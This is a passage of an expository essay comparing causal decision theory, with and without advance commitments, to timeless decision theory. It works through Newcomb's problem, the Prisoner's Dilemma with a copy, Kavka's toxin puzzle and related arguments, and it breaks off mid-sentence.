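# Causal Decision Theory with Commitments Compared with Timeless Decision Theory

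## Newcomb's problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy, and causal decision theory

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes, and it remains one of the two standard theories of rational choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) proposed a rival, timeless decision theory (TDT), under which one should choose as if setting the output of the computation one is running, wherever that computation or a simulation of it occurs. The two rules agree about most ordinary choices but can disagree when someone has predicted an agent's choice and acted on the prediction, or when another agent reasons in exactly the same way. In the best-known cases of this kind,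 agents that follow CDT end up with less. They can foresee this, so they have a reason to commit in advance to a different choice if they have the means.

### Decision problems, expected utility and dominance

A decision problem consists of the acts open to an agent, the possible states of the world, and the outcomes. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a state specifies the outside circumstances that determine the outcome of each act. The book's example is a person who can block one of two mine shafts against a flood without knowing which of them holds ten miners. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, and blocking the wrong one kills all ten. If the person blocks neither, one miner dies, whichever shaft they are in.

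The expected utility of an act is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. Suppose the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft and each life saved counts as one unit of utility. Blocking either shaft then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Blocking neither has an expected utility of 9, so an agent that maximises expected utility leaves both shafts open, even though it knows that blocking one of them would save everybody.

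One act *dominates* another if it leads to a better outcome in every state. An agent can then choose between them without considering the probabilities of the states, and choosing the dominated act looks like a clear mistake. But dominance reasoning goes wrong if the act helps to determine the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who concludes that he should not study for an exam because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He wrongly treats passing and failing as states that hold regardless of what he does, when studying makes passing more likely.

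So the states must be independent of the acts, and there is more than one kind of independence. A state is *probabilistically* independent of an act if learning that the agent performs the act does not change the probability of the state. It is *causally* independent of the act if the act does not influence whether the state obtains. In the student's case neither kind holds. But a state can be causally independent of an act without being probabilistically independent of it, because an act may be good evidence for a state that it does nothing to bring about. Causal decision theorists require only causal independence. In Yudkowsky's wording of their principle, an agent that prefers A to B given X, and also prefers A to B given not-X, should prefer A to B provided that its choice cannot causally affect X.

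### The causal formula

CDT assigns each act *a* the following expected utility, where the sum runs over all possible outcomes *o*:

EU(*a*) = Σ u(*o*) × p(*o* | do(*a*))

Here u(*o*) is the utility of outcome *o*, and p(*o* | do(*a*)) is the probability of *o* if the agent intervenes to bring about *a*. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evaluating do(*a*) means setting the act to *a*, recomputing everything causally downstream of it, and leaving everything else unchanged. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains how to do this in models where every variable has its own equation. The equation that normally determines the act is deleted, and the constant *a* replaces the act wherever it appears in the other equations. The agent's character and history, which would ordinarily explain its choice, keep their probabilities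 but no longer provide any information about the act.

Evidential decision theory (EDT), the other standard theory, uses the ordinary conditional probability p(*o* | *a*) instead of p(*o* | do(*a*)), so it rates an act higher when the act is evidence of a good outcome, even if the act doesn't cause that outcome.

The usual argument for the causal version uses a medical example. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an imaginary world in which smoking does not cause lung cancer, but an arterial lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An agent in that world values smoking at 1,000 and escaping cancer at 1,000,000. Smokers are more likely to have the lesion, so smoking is evidence of a higher cancer risk. But refraining does not remove the lesion, so under the causal formula smoking is worth 1,000 more than refraining, whatever the probability of cancer.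 Most people who accept the story agree that the agent may as well smoke.

Some writers on CDT use Pearl's notation, some work with the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I took this box, I would get a million", and others average over hypotheses about what depends causally on the agent's act. These versions give the same recommendation in cases like Newcomb's problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so the choice among them does not affect what follows.

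### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both, and it keeps whatever it takes. Earlier, a predictor studied the agent and forecast its choice. If the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, it put the million inside; if it expected the agent to take both, it left the opaque box empty. The predictor is right 90% of the time, both about agents that take one box and about agents that take both. The agent knows all this and wants only to get as much money as possible.

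| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor has finished its work by the time the agent chooses, so nothing the agent does now can alter the contents of the opaque box. Let *q* be the probability, in the agent's view, that the box is full. Since the act is not a cause of the contents, *q* is the same under do(take one) and do(take both). Taking only the opaque box is worth

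*q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × $0 = $1,000,000*q*.

Taking both is worth

*q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000 = $1,000,000*q* + $1,000.

The difference is $1,000 for any value of *q*. Taking both boxes dominates taking one, so an agent that follows CDT takes both without needing to know how likely the million is. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. She would advise taking both boxes whether she had seen a million there or nothing. The agent therefore knows what she would advise and can follow that advice even if no such friend exists.

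Now consider how agents fare on average. Of those that take one box, 90% find the million and 10% find nothing:

0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000.

Of those that take both, 90% get only the visible thousand, and the predictor's errors hand the rest both sums:

0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) gives the same two figures as the values EDT assigns to the two acts. An evidential agent therefore takes one box. It would do so even with a much less accurate predictor, since Neal puts the threshold for these payoffs at 50.05% accuracy.

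Taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more than taking one, yet agents that take both average $799,000 less, because *q* differs between the two groups. Among agents that take one box, the opaque box is full 90% of the time. They average $900,000, and would have averaged $901,000 if they had switched to both boxes at the last moment, with the contents unchanged. Among agents that take both, the opaque box is full 10% of the time. They average $101,000, and would have averaged $100,000 if they had switched to one box at the last moment. The gap between the groups comes from what the predictor did earlier, which a causal agent treats as something it can't affect by the time it chooses.

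Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal agent clever enough to follow the dominance argument can see that it will take both boxes, and that a competent predictor can see this too. With a 90% predictor, the agent should therefore set *q*, its probability that the million is there, at about 0.1 and expect about $101,000. It still takes both boxes because it expects only about $100,000 from taking one.

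Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) about the puzzle objected that the dominance argument assumes the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. They are not, since the million is much more likely to be there if the agent takes one box. A causal decision theorist can grant the correlation and deny that it matters, because the dominance principle requires causal independence, which holds in this problem. People who take one box do better on average, but after fifty-seven years philosophers still disagree about whether this shows that they chose better.

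One advantage of a 90% accurate predictor over a perfect one is that it needs no magic. Neal describes one that sorts people into categories by education, blood pressure and the like, and predicts whichever choice has been more common in the person's category. But the agent must not know too much about the method. If a philosophy student knows that the predictor used only her field of study, and that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, she can infer before deciding that the opaque box is empty. Then the 90% figure no longer applies to her choice, and even an evidential agent would take both boxes.

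The other advantage concerns what CDT recommends. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the agent's thinking in full. If having a mind depends only on the right functional organisation, the simulation would itself be a conscious chooser, and an agent in front of the boxes could not tell whether it was the original or the simulation. Its choice might therefore cause the predictor to fill the box, and Neal concludes that CDT then recommends taking one box. This argument depends on a contested view of consciousness and on a predictor that simulates the agent. If the predictor instead uses statistics or a study of the agent's habits, the calculation above still applies.

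### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy

In the traditional Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners in separate rooms each decide whether to keep silent or confess. Keeping silent helps the other prisoner, so writers call it *cooperating* and call confessing *defecting*. In the version below, the players meet only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. The numbers are utilities, with one's own payoff first.

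| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These utilities have to include everything a player cares about. *Modelling Rational Agents*, the textbook's first chapter, notes that an agent that cared about its partner's fate would have different utilities, and defection might then no longer be the better act. Here each player cares only about its own score.

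Suppose next that the other player is a copy, another agent that runs the same decision procedure on the same inputs. The two are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Let *r* be the probability the agent assigns to the copy cooperating. The agent's choice cannot affect the copy's, so *r* is the same under do(cooperate) and do(defect). Cooperating is worth 3*r*, and defecting is worth 5*r* + 1 × (1 − *r*) = 4*r* + 1. Defecting is therefore better by *r* + 1, which is between 1 and 2 for any *r*. It dominates cooperating, so the causal agent defects.

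The copy goes through the same steps and also defects, so each gets 1. If the shared procedure had led to cooperation, each would have gotten 3.

The two cells of the table in which one player cooperates and the other defects can never occur between exact copies, but the causal calculation still includes them. When a causal agent evaluates do(defect), it changes its own act and holds the copy's act at its old probability, so it considers a case in which it defects against a cooperating copy and collects 5. An evidential agent instead conditions on its own choice. It treats its cooperation as certain evidence that the copy cooperates too, so it compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

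In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem, with each prisoner facing a Newcomb problem of his own. In his version, each prisoner can take or leave a thousand dollars, and gets a million if the other prisoner leaves his thousand. Each then gets the million if and only if a certain process, over which he has no influence, comes out in a way that would justify predicting that he leaves his thousand. That process is the predictor's forecast in Newcomb's problem and the other prisoner's decision in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since one good way to predict a person is to build a replica, put it in the same predicament and watch what it does. Lewis added that the forecast could come before, during or after the choice, so long as the choice has no effect on it.

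With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the Prisoner's Dilemma matches Newcomb's problem slightly less closely, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while taking the visible box always adds $1,000. The reasoning is still the same, and Lewis accepted its consequence in both problems. He would take the $1,000 however reliable the predictor was, and defect however alike the prisoners were.

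### The wish to be bound

The discussion so far assumes that the agent meets the problem after the prediction has been made or when the copy is already in its room. A causal agent that sees the problem coming has reason to commit itself beforehand. In Yudkowsky's example, a person gains the power to make resolutions that carry through automatically, with no chance to reconsider, and resolves before the predictor arrives to take only the opaque box. Because this resolution helps cause the prediction, it is an excellent act by the causal formula, even though the same person, standing in front of the boxes later, would wish to be free to take both. Similarly, an agent that expects to be copied would want to bind itself to cooperate beforehand, if the copy will inherit the binding.

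Defenders of CDT can accept this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may hold that cultivating a disposition to take one box is rational even though taking one box is irrational. A commitment here is a step taken at one time that fixes what the agent will do later, whatever it would then prefer. An agent that follows CDT and can take such steps is a committed causal agent.

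A timeless agent chooses as if setting the output of its computation wherever that computation occurs, including in its copy and in a predictor that models its reasoning. It therefore takes one box and cooperates with its copy without having bound itself to do so. An unbound causal agent gets a lower average payoff in both problems, and if it foresaw them, it would want to be bound. Would being able to bind itself let it do as well as the timeless agent, even on problems it never foresaw?

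## What a commitment made in advance does, and what it requires

An agent can commit itself physically, like someone who hands their car keys to a friend before a party, or mentally, by making a resolution that carries through automatically. Either way, committing is an act with causal effects, so an agent that follows CDT can calculate the expected utility of committing as it would for any other act.

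Neither a prediction about oneself nor a plan one remains free to revise is a commitment. A person who is certain that she will take both boxes can still take only one. *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman 1998) explains that people make plans because they have limited time and attention for reasoning, and because they can't organise their lives or coordinate with others unless they can predict their own actions. Plans would serve neither purpose if people reconsidered them at every step, so people tend to keep to their plans but can still revise them when circumstances change. For example, someone who planned to drive to work will take the train if the road floods.

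A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way. Someone may be disposed to take one box because of her upbringing or temperament, and a predictor that notices this will fill the box just as it would for someone who had committed in advance. But she did nothing to acquire this disposition, so there was no act for CDT to recommend.

A commitment pays for a causal agent only under these conditions:

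- The agent foresees the problem.
- It has some means of binding itself.
- It uses them before the other party predicts or moves.
- The other party reads the commitment correctly, or does so often enough.
- The commitment costs less than it brings in.

### What a commitment is worth in Newcomb's problem

Let *c* be the probability that the opaque box is full if the agent has committed itself to taking one box, and *n* the probability that it is full if the agent has not. The committed agent gets $1,000,000*c* on average. The uncommitted causal agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000,000*n* + $1,000. The commitment is therefore worth

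$1,000,000 × (*c* − *n*) − $1,000.

The probabilities *c* and *n* can differ because the commitment comes before the prediction and helps to cause it, whereas an agent already in front of the boxes uses a single probability *q* for both of its acts. If the predictor is right 90% of the time about both committed and uncommitted agents, *c* is 0.9, *n* is 0.1, and the commitment is worth $799,000.

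That is also the most that a causal agent who cares only about the average sum would pay for it. Suppose the agent pays $700,000 for a device that will stop it from touching the transparent box. One time in ten, it will pay and then find the opaque box empty. It still averages $200,000 after the payment, compared with $101,000 without the device.

For a predictor with accuracy *p*, the value of the commitment comes to $2,000,000*p* − $1,001,000.

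| Predictor's accuracy | Average if committed to one box | Average if uncommitted | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | none |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 | $199,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |

A causal agent therefore wants a free commitment to taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, the same threshold above which an evidential agent in front of the boxes takes only one. The evidential agent takes into account the correlation between its act and the contents of the box, and the causal agent can do the same if it decides early enough for its decision to cause that correlation.

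If the agent commits after the predictor has left, *c* equals *n* and the agent loses $1,000. It loses the same amount if the predictor ignores commitments. Neal's predictor, for example, sorts people by characteristics such as education and blood pressure, so it would put a resolute philosophy student in the same category as her irresolute classmates.

Gibbard and Harper, two early causal decision theorists, described Newcomb's problem as having the same structure as medical cases like the smoking example. Yudkowsky uses commitment to distinguish them. In his version of the medical case, a gene causes both fatal throat abscesses and a tendency to chew gum, and chewing gum gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die; among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die. Chewers still die far more often overall, because most chewers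 have the gene. But a commitment to avoid gum would not remove the gene, and nobody would respond to it as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem. It would only raise the agent's risk, with or without the gene, so a causal agent would turn it down even if it were free.

### A commitment that the other player has to notice

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is assumed to be good at reading people. Against an ordinary opponent, committing in advance can leave a player worse off. Yudkowsky discusses a game from a 1985 paper by the philosopher Edward McClennen. It has two players, Row and Column. Row first chooses between No-D and D, then Column chooses between No-U and U. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

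| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays No-D | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays D | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better by playing U whatever Row has done, getting 4 instead of 3 if Row played No-D and 2 instead of 1 if Row played D. Row can see this, expects U, and plays D to get 2 instead of 1. Each player ends up with 2, although No-D followed by No-U would have given Row 4 and Column 3. Only Column has a dominant act here, whereas both players have one in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Row would willingly play No-D if Row could rely on Column to answer with No-U, so McClennen attributes this outcome to Column's own disposition to maximise.

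Suppose Column can pay 0.2 for a device that prevents it from playing U. If Row knows about the device, Row plays No-D, and Column gets 2.8 (3 minus the price) instead of 2. Column would gain from the device at any price below 1.

Suppose the device lowers Column's payoff by 0.2 whatever happens. If Row does not know about the device, Row still expects U and plays D. Column then has to answer with No-U and gets its worst payoff, 1, which the device reduces to 0.8. If Row notices the device with probability *s*, Column's expected payoff is 2.8*s* + 0.8 × (1 − *s*), which is more than 2 only if *s* is above 0.6.

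Yudkowsky points out that Column would be wiser to make a conditional commitment, to play No-U if Row plays No-D. Column is then still free to answer D with U. If Row fails to notice the commitment, Column gets 1.8 instead of 0.8, so the device is worth buying whenever *s* is above 0.2. The conditional commitment also gives Row a stronger reason to cooperate, because playing D against it gets Row only 2, compared with 3 against an unconditional commitment.

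### Ulysses and the resolute chooser

Ulysses had a different reason for binding himself. Before reaching the Sirens he wanted to sail past them, but he knew that he would want to steer towards them once he heard their song, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. Decision theorists use the term *sophisticated* chooser for an agent that foresees its later preferences and plans around them. McClennen regarded sophisticated choice as second best, because the agent keeps using resources to bind itself, which an agent with steady preferences would not need to do.

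McClennen preferred the *resolute* chooser, which adopts a plan and later carries it out without a commitment device, even if it would by then prefer something else. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) objects that the standard theory of rational choice lets an agent treat a rule only as a maxim, not as a real constraint on its choices. As *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* presents his view, the later self has an incentive to keep to a plan it no longer likes when resolute choice gives the best result for the person's earlier and later selves taken together.

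Unlike Ulysses's preferences, Column's never change. Both before and after Row moves, Column would rather get 4 by playing U than 3 by playing No-U. Column binds itself to change what Row does. A private resolution would have been enough for Ulysses if he could have kept it, but making one could leave Column much worse off, because Row might not believe it or even know about it.

The causal agent in Newcomb's problem resembles Column. It prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 at every moment, and it commits itself only to influence the predictor. A causal decision theorist can therefore deny that wanting to commit reveals any inconsistency. It is reasonable to evaluate deciding on one box today differently from deciding on it tomorrow, because only today's decision has a good effect on the prediction.

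Yudkowsky states this reply and challenges it. He proposes calling an agent inconsistent if it would pay to make a decision early even though making the same decision later would lead to the same outcome. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees last-minute decisions as accurately as earlier commitments, so people who decide on one box at the last minute do just as well as people who committed to it in advance. The causal decision theorist will object that only those who committed in advance *caused* the million to be there.

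Yudkowsky challenges this objection with a case in which the evidential agent has a similar problem. Experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other for vanilla. Subjects who drank the chocolate soda will get $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. Among those who choose each flavour, 90% drank the matching soda. When choosing an ice cream, an evidential agent expects $900,000 from chocolate and $101,000 from vanilla, so it eats chocolate. Before drinking the soda, it would rather commit to vanilla, because that adds $1,000 to an even chance of the million. Its payoff doesn't depend on when it decides. The agent could defend its change of preference by saying that its decision provided different evidence at different times. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who rejects this defence should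 also reject the causal agent's defence that its decision had different causal relations at different times.

A defender of CDT can answer that reasons for choosing an act come from what it causes, not from what it indicates. That is the original disagreement between causal and evidential theorists, and Yudkowsky admits that he has not yet made the case for judging consistency by outcomes alone. His comparison does show that even a causal agent that foresees everything loses whatever it has to pay for its commitment. It averages $900,000 minus that price, while an agent that takes one box without having bound itself averages the full $900,000.

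### Binding a copy

If an agent commits to cooperating before it is copied, and the commitment also binds the copy, each player gets 3 instead of 1. The commitment is a cause of both acts, so the causal formula counts the effects of both acts in the commitment's value, and the agent would give up to 2 units of utility to make it. But some commitments do not carry over to the copy. A resolution fixed in the agent's mind presumably would, whereas a contract that fines the original for defecting might leave the copy free to defect.

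Now suppose the agent thinks of committing only after the copy exists. Its commitment would bind only itself, so committing to cooperate is no better than cooperating, and defecting dominates cooperating. The copy is considering the same commitment and will reach the same conclusion, but the agent's choice does not cause the copy's. The causal agent therefore declines to commit and defects, and so does the copy.

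A conditional commitment can still help if each player can see whether the other has made it. One example is "cooperate if the other player has made this same commitment, and otherwise defect". An agent that makes this commitment gets 3 if the copy has made it too, and otherwise gets 1 because both players defect. An agent that doesn't make it gets 1 in either case, because both players defect whatever the copy has done. Making the commitment is therefore never worse, and it is better if there is any chance that the copy makes it too. If making the commitment lowers the agent's payoff by *k*, it is worth making when the probability that the copy makes it is greater than *k*/2.

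Here CDT recommends the commitment even if the agent assumes it has no influence on whether its copy commits. But both players must be able to inspect each other's commitments before they act, and copies in separate rooms with no means of communication cannot do this.

### Can a resolution bind without a device?

A device may be expensive or unavailable, while making up one's mind seems to be free. *The Toxin Puzzle*, by the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1983), examines whether making up one's mind is enough to bind a causal agent. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if a brain scanner shows at midnight tonight that you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours before you are due to drink.

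You would gladly accept a day of illness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You know this tonight, so you expect not to drink. Planning to form the intention now and change your mind after midnight doesn't work, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink.

You could give yourself a reason to drink by hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't, or by signing a contract that would then give all your money to your least favourite political party. The billionaire's terms forbid such arrangements, as well as hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. Kavka concludes that without them you would find it extremely difficult or impossible to form the intention. In his view, intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. The billionaire's offer gives you a strong reason to intend to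 drink, but you have no reason to drink, and an intention needs a reason for the act itself, much as a belief needs evidence.

If Kavka is right, a causal agent that understands its own reasoning cannot commit itself to taking one box merely by wanting to be committed, because it knows that it will recalculate in front of the boxes and favour taking both. The mind that Yudkowsky imagines, which carries out its resolutions automatically, avoids this problem only because its resolutions work like commitment devices.

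David Gauthier, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), argues that it is rational to drink the toxin. He begins by observing that almost everyone would accept a good enough device for committing themselves to drink it. Suppose you could be strapped to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth and a timer that released the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of your intention, the million would be worth a miserable night and a day's illness. Surely it would be better still to sleep in your own bed, having made up your mind to drink the toxin in the morning. Gauthier concludes that we should judge ways of deliberating by their whole effect on how well one's life goes, including the opportunities they open up. People who deliberate in a way that lets them keep such intentions can collect the million, so he counts both their way of deliberating and the drinking it leads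 to as rational.

His rule allows people to break some commitments. When the time comes to act, an agent compares how well it expects its life to go if it keeps the commitment with how well it would have expected its life to go if it had made none, and it keeps the commitment if the first is at least as good. Someone who foolishly promised to attend an unimportant meeting, and who needs the time to prepare for a crucial interview, may break the promise. Someone who offered $100 for an object that the owner would have sold for $50 should still pay if the object is worth $100 to her, because the deal is at least as good as no deal. The rule also supports keeping a commitment to drink the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. It supports keeping a resolution to take one box as well, because the agent expects $900,000 from keeping it and would have expected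 about $101,000 if it had never made it.

Under Gauthier's rule, a person should not carry out a threat that has failed. Gauthier imagines two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane. One threatens to let it decay if the other stops helping, and the other stops anyway. Carrying out the threat would now leave the first farmer worse off than if he had never made it, so he should not. A farmer who knows this about himself cannot sincerely make the threat. A commitment device does not have this limit, because it would carry out the threat regardless.

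Derek Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) describes a case that shows why Gauthier needed such a limit. Two people are on a desert island, and one regularly threatens to explode a bomb in order to enslave the other. The second person makes himself someone who ignores threats, which is the best disposition he can have. In a momentary lapse, the first then threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If it is always rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire, the second person should refuse and die. Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted this but later revised his view. Under the test in *Assure and Threaten*, the second person should hand over the coconut, because ignoring this threat would turn out worse for him than never having become a threat-ignorer.

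Bratman rejects both the sophisticated and the resolute accounts of when to stick to an intention. According to Alberts in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman finds resolution too rigid because it leaves people unable to respond to a new ranking of their options, and he thinks sophistication cannot explain why someone should sometimes hold to an intention against her present ranking. He proposes a "no-regret" condition instead. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010), which offers a counterexample to Bratman's account, describes the condition in terms of a later standpoint from which the person looks back on both the intention and the moment of action.

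The condition distinguishes cases of temptation from the toxin puzzle. Someone who plans to stop after one glass of wine and then drinks the bottle will probably wish the next morning that she had kept to her plan. Someone who drank the toxin gained nothing by drinking it, because the money was already in the bank. She has no reason to be glad that she kept her resolution, though she may well be glad that she formed it. A person who has left the visible $1,000 behind is in the same position. Gauthier notes that he and Bratman disagree about the toxin puzzle.

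In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman adds that people often keep to an intention out of habit, without deliberating, and that such habits can be reasonable because of their general effects. This may be how people keep many of their resolutions. But he restricts the point to avoid "rule-worship", which means following a useful rule even when one can see that breaking it would be better. An agent facing Newcomb's boxes, with time to think and a clear view of the causal facts, can hardly claim to be saving effort by not reconsidering.

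Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, observes that philosophers of action expect the puzzle to reveal limits on the intentions people can form by deliberating, but disagree about what those limits are. A causal agent faces the same difficulty however that debate is resolved. Gauthier's argument gives such an agent a reason to become someone who deliberates the way Gauthier does, but it does not show that the agent can keep a bare resolution while still evaluating each act by that act's own effects.

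### Does the committed agent still follow CDT?

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), Wolfgang Spohn argues that a causal decision theorist should take one box. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but he came to think that defenders of a theory of rationality should not complain that the world rewards irrationality.

The usual causal diagram of Newcomb's problem has arrows to the money from the agent's act and from the prediction, but no arrow between the act and the prediction. Spohn adds a separate node for the agent's decision, which is the whole state of belief, desire and intention that produces the act. If the agent decides only in front of the boxes, the decision comes too late to affect the prediction, and taking both boxes is right. If the agent decides before the prediction is made, the decision can cause both the prediction and the act. An agent that uses the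 causal formula to make this early decision will choose one box.

Spohn then removes the decision from the diagram and represents its influence with an arrow from the act to the prediction. The arrow means only that the decision causes both, though it looks like backward causation. He uses a variant of the smoking example to show that the reasoning is still causal. If the desire to smoke itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, a rational person would avoid having the desire and therefore would not smoke.

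Spohn treats the toxin puzzle in the same way. If a person decides before midnight to drink the toxin, her decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and the next day she drinks it without further thought. On Spohn's account, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so if she expects to decide again tomorrow, she has not yet decided from her own point of view.

This is a fair account of what it means to have decided, and it makes Spohn's decided agent a committed agent in the strict sense. But Spohn builds the refusal to reconsider into the definition, while Kavka asked whether a person who can foresee tomorrow's reasons can get into that state. Spohn's diagrams show that CDT recommends an early and binding decision to anyone who can make one, but not that such a decision is possible without a device.

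In the usual telling of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns about the boxes only when standing in front of them. Spohn replies that the agent may have been committed to one box all along and may discover this by deliberating, just as people have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering the question. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. An agent that was "committed all along" never took a step to bind itself, so it has only a disposition. A predictor may well reward that disposition, but CDT did not recommend acquiring it, because the agent never faced that choice. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also reaches the one-box answer, but by adding non-causal knowledge to the causal model.

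On the opposing view, an agent follows CDT at a given moment only if the act it chooses at that moment has the best causal consequences. Whether a committed agent does this depends on how the commitment works. If a device has locked the transparent box, the agent has no choice left to make, and all its earlier choices followed CDT. If the agent can reach the box but leaves it alone because of an earlier resolution, it is following a rule that is not part of CDT, since taking both boxes is still worth $1,000 more by CDT's formula.

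A simple program illustrates the second case. It has a list of problems with a fixed response to each, and it calculates causal expected utilities only when a problem isn't on the list. Even if CDT supplied every response on the list, the program no longer applies CDT to each choice as it comes. The predictor responds to what the program will do, so the million depends on whether the list has an entry for Newcomb's problem. To add that entry, someone must have thought of the problem or of a class that includes it.

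## Problems that arrive without warning, and the general resolution as a reply

A list of fixed responses helps only with the problems on it. Yudkowsky argues that this limitation puts the committed causal agent at a disadvantage, and he makes the comparison with an imaginary agent, Gloria.

Gloria's rule depends on an agent's *decision-type*, which is the choice the agent is disposed to make in a given problem, whether or not it has made it yet. A problem is *decision-determined* if the only thing about the agent that affects the outcome is its decision-type. A problem is *action-determined* if the only thing about the agent that affects the outcome is what it has already done. Buying bread is action-determined, because the baker hands over the loaf once the customer has paid. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because the predictor fills the opaque box based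 on a choice the agent has not yet made.

Given a full description of a decision-determined problem, Gloria works out the average payoff for each decision-type and makes the choice of the type with the highest average. In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000, so Gloria takes one box. She doesn't have to believe that her act changes what is in the box. Yudkowsky points out that she could be a short computer program that reads a description of the problem from a file. He designed TDT so that an agent makes the same choices as Gloria, and therefore gets the same results, on decision-determined problems that the agent fully understands.

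### The argument from lack of warning

Yudkowsky's argument has four premises:

1. The predictor responds only to what an agent will choose, and not to why or when the agent settled on it.
2. Gloria takes one box whether she hears about the problem before or after the prediction.
3. A causal agent that hears about the problem before the prediction, and can commit itself, commits itself to taking one box.
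4. A causal agent that hears about the problem after the prediction takes both boxes, since no commitment it makes now can change their contents.

Gloria averages $900,000 with or without warning. The causal agent also averages $900,000 if it has warning and its commitment is free. Without warning, the causal agent averages $101,000, which is $799,000 less than Gloria.

Causal decision theorists can accept this description of how their own agent behaves. The argument's assumption about the predictor is more open to question, because it doesn't hold in every version of the problem. In a footnote to his original paper, Nozick had the predictor leave the box empty for anyone it expected to decide by flipping a coin, so two agents could take the same box and be treated differently. Neal's predictor is a clearer exception, because Gloria's reasoning doesn't affect her education or blood pressure,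 and she has no advantage over a causal agent in the same category.

The predictor must also be able to forecast Gloria's choice in a problem she hasn't heard of yet. She has no intention for it to detect, so it has to know how she makes decisions. People often make forecasts like this about each other, such as predicting that a thrifty friend will turn down an expensive holiday that nobody has offered her yet.

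### Three failures of foresight

An agent can lack warning in different ways, and some of them do a committed causal agent little harm:

- It knows about a problem but not when the problem will come, or whether it will come at all.
- It knows what kind of problem to expect but not the details that determine the best choice.
- It has never conceived of that kind of problem.

An agent that doesn't know when a problem will come can make a standing commitment. Yudkowsky describes a program that maximises causal expected utility "unless faced with Newcomb's Problem", in which case it takes one box. A causal agent would adopt this exception even if it thought the problem unlikely. If the chance of ever meeting a 90% accurate predictor is one in a thousand, the exception is worth 0.001 × $799,000 = $799.

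If the agent doesn't know the details of a problem in advance, it needs to commit to a rule instead of an act. Suppose it expects a 90% accurate predictor to offer it two boxes, with $1,000 in the transparent one, but doesn't know how much the opaque one might hold. If that amount is $1,000,000, committing to one box is excellent. If it is only $1,010, one-boxing agents average $909 and two-boxing agents average $1,101, so committing to one box loses $192 on average. The agent can avoid this loss by committing to take one box only if 80% of the amount the opaque box might hold is more than the visible sum.

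But an agent can write this rule only if it has thought of predictors who put money in boxes. Nobody could have listed Newcomb's problem before 1960, and there may be other kinds of problem that nobody has thought of yet. A causal agent that makes commitments for one kind of problem at a time has no protection against these.

Let *f* be the share of Newcomb problems that the agent foresees well enough to have made the right commitment before the prediction. If commitments are free, and the predictor is as accurate about surprised agents as about others, the committed causal agent averages

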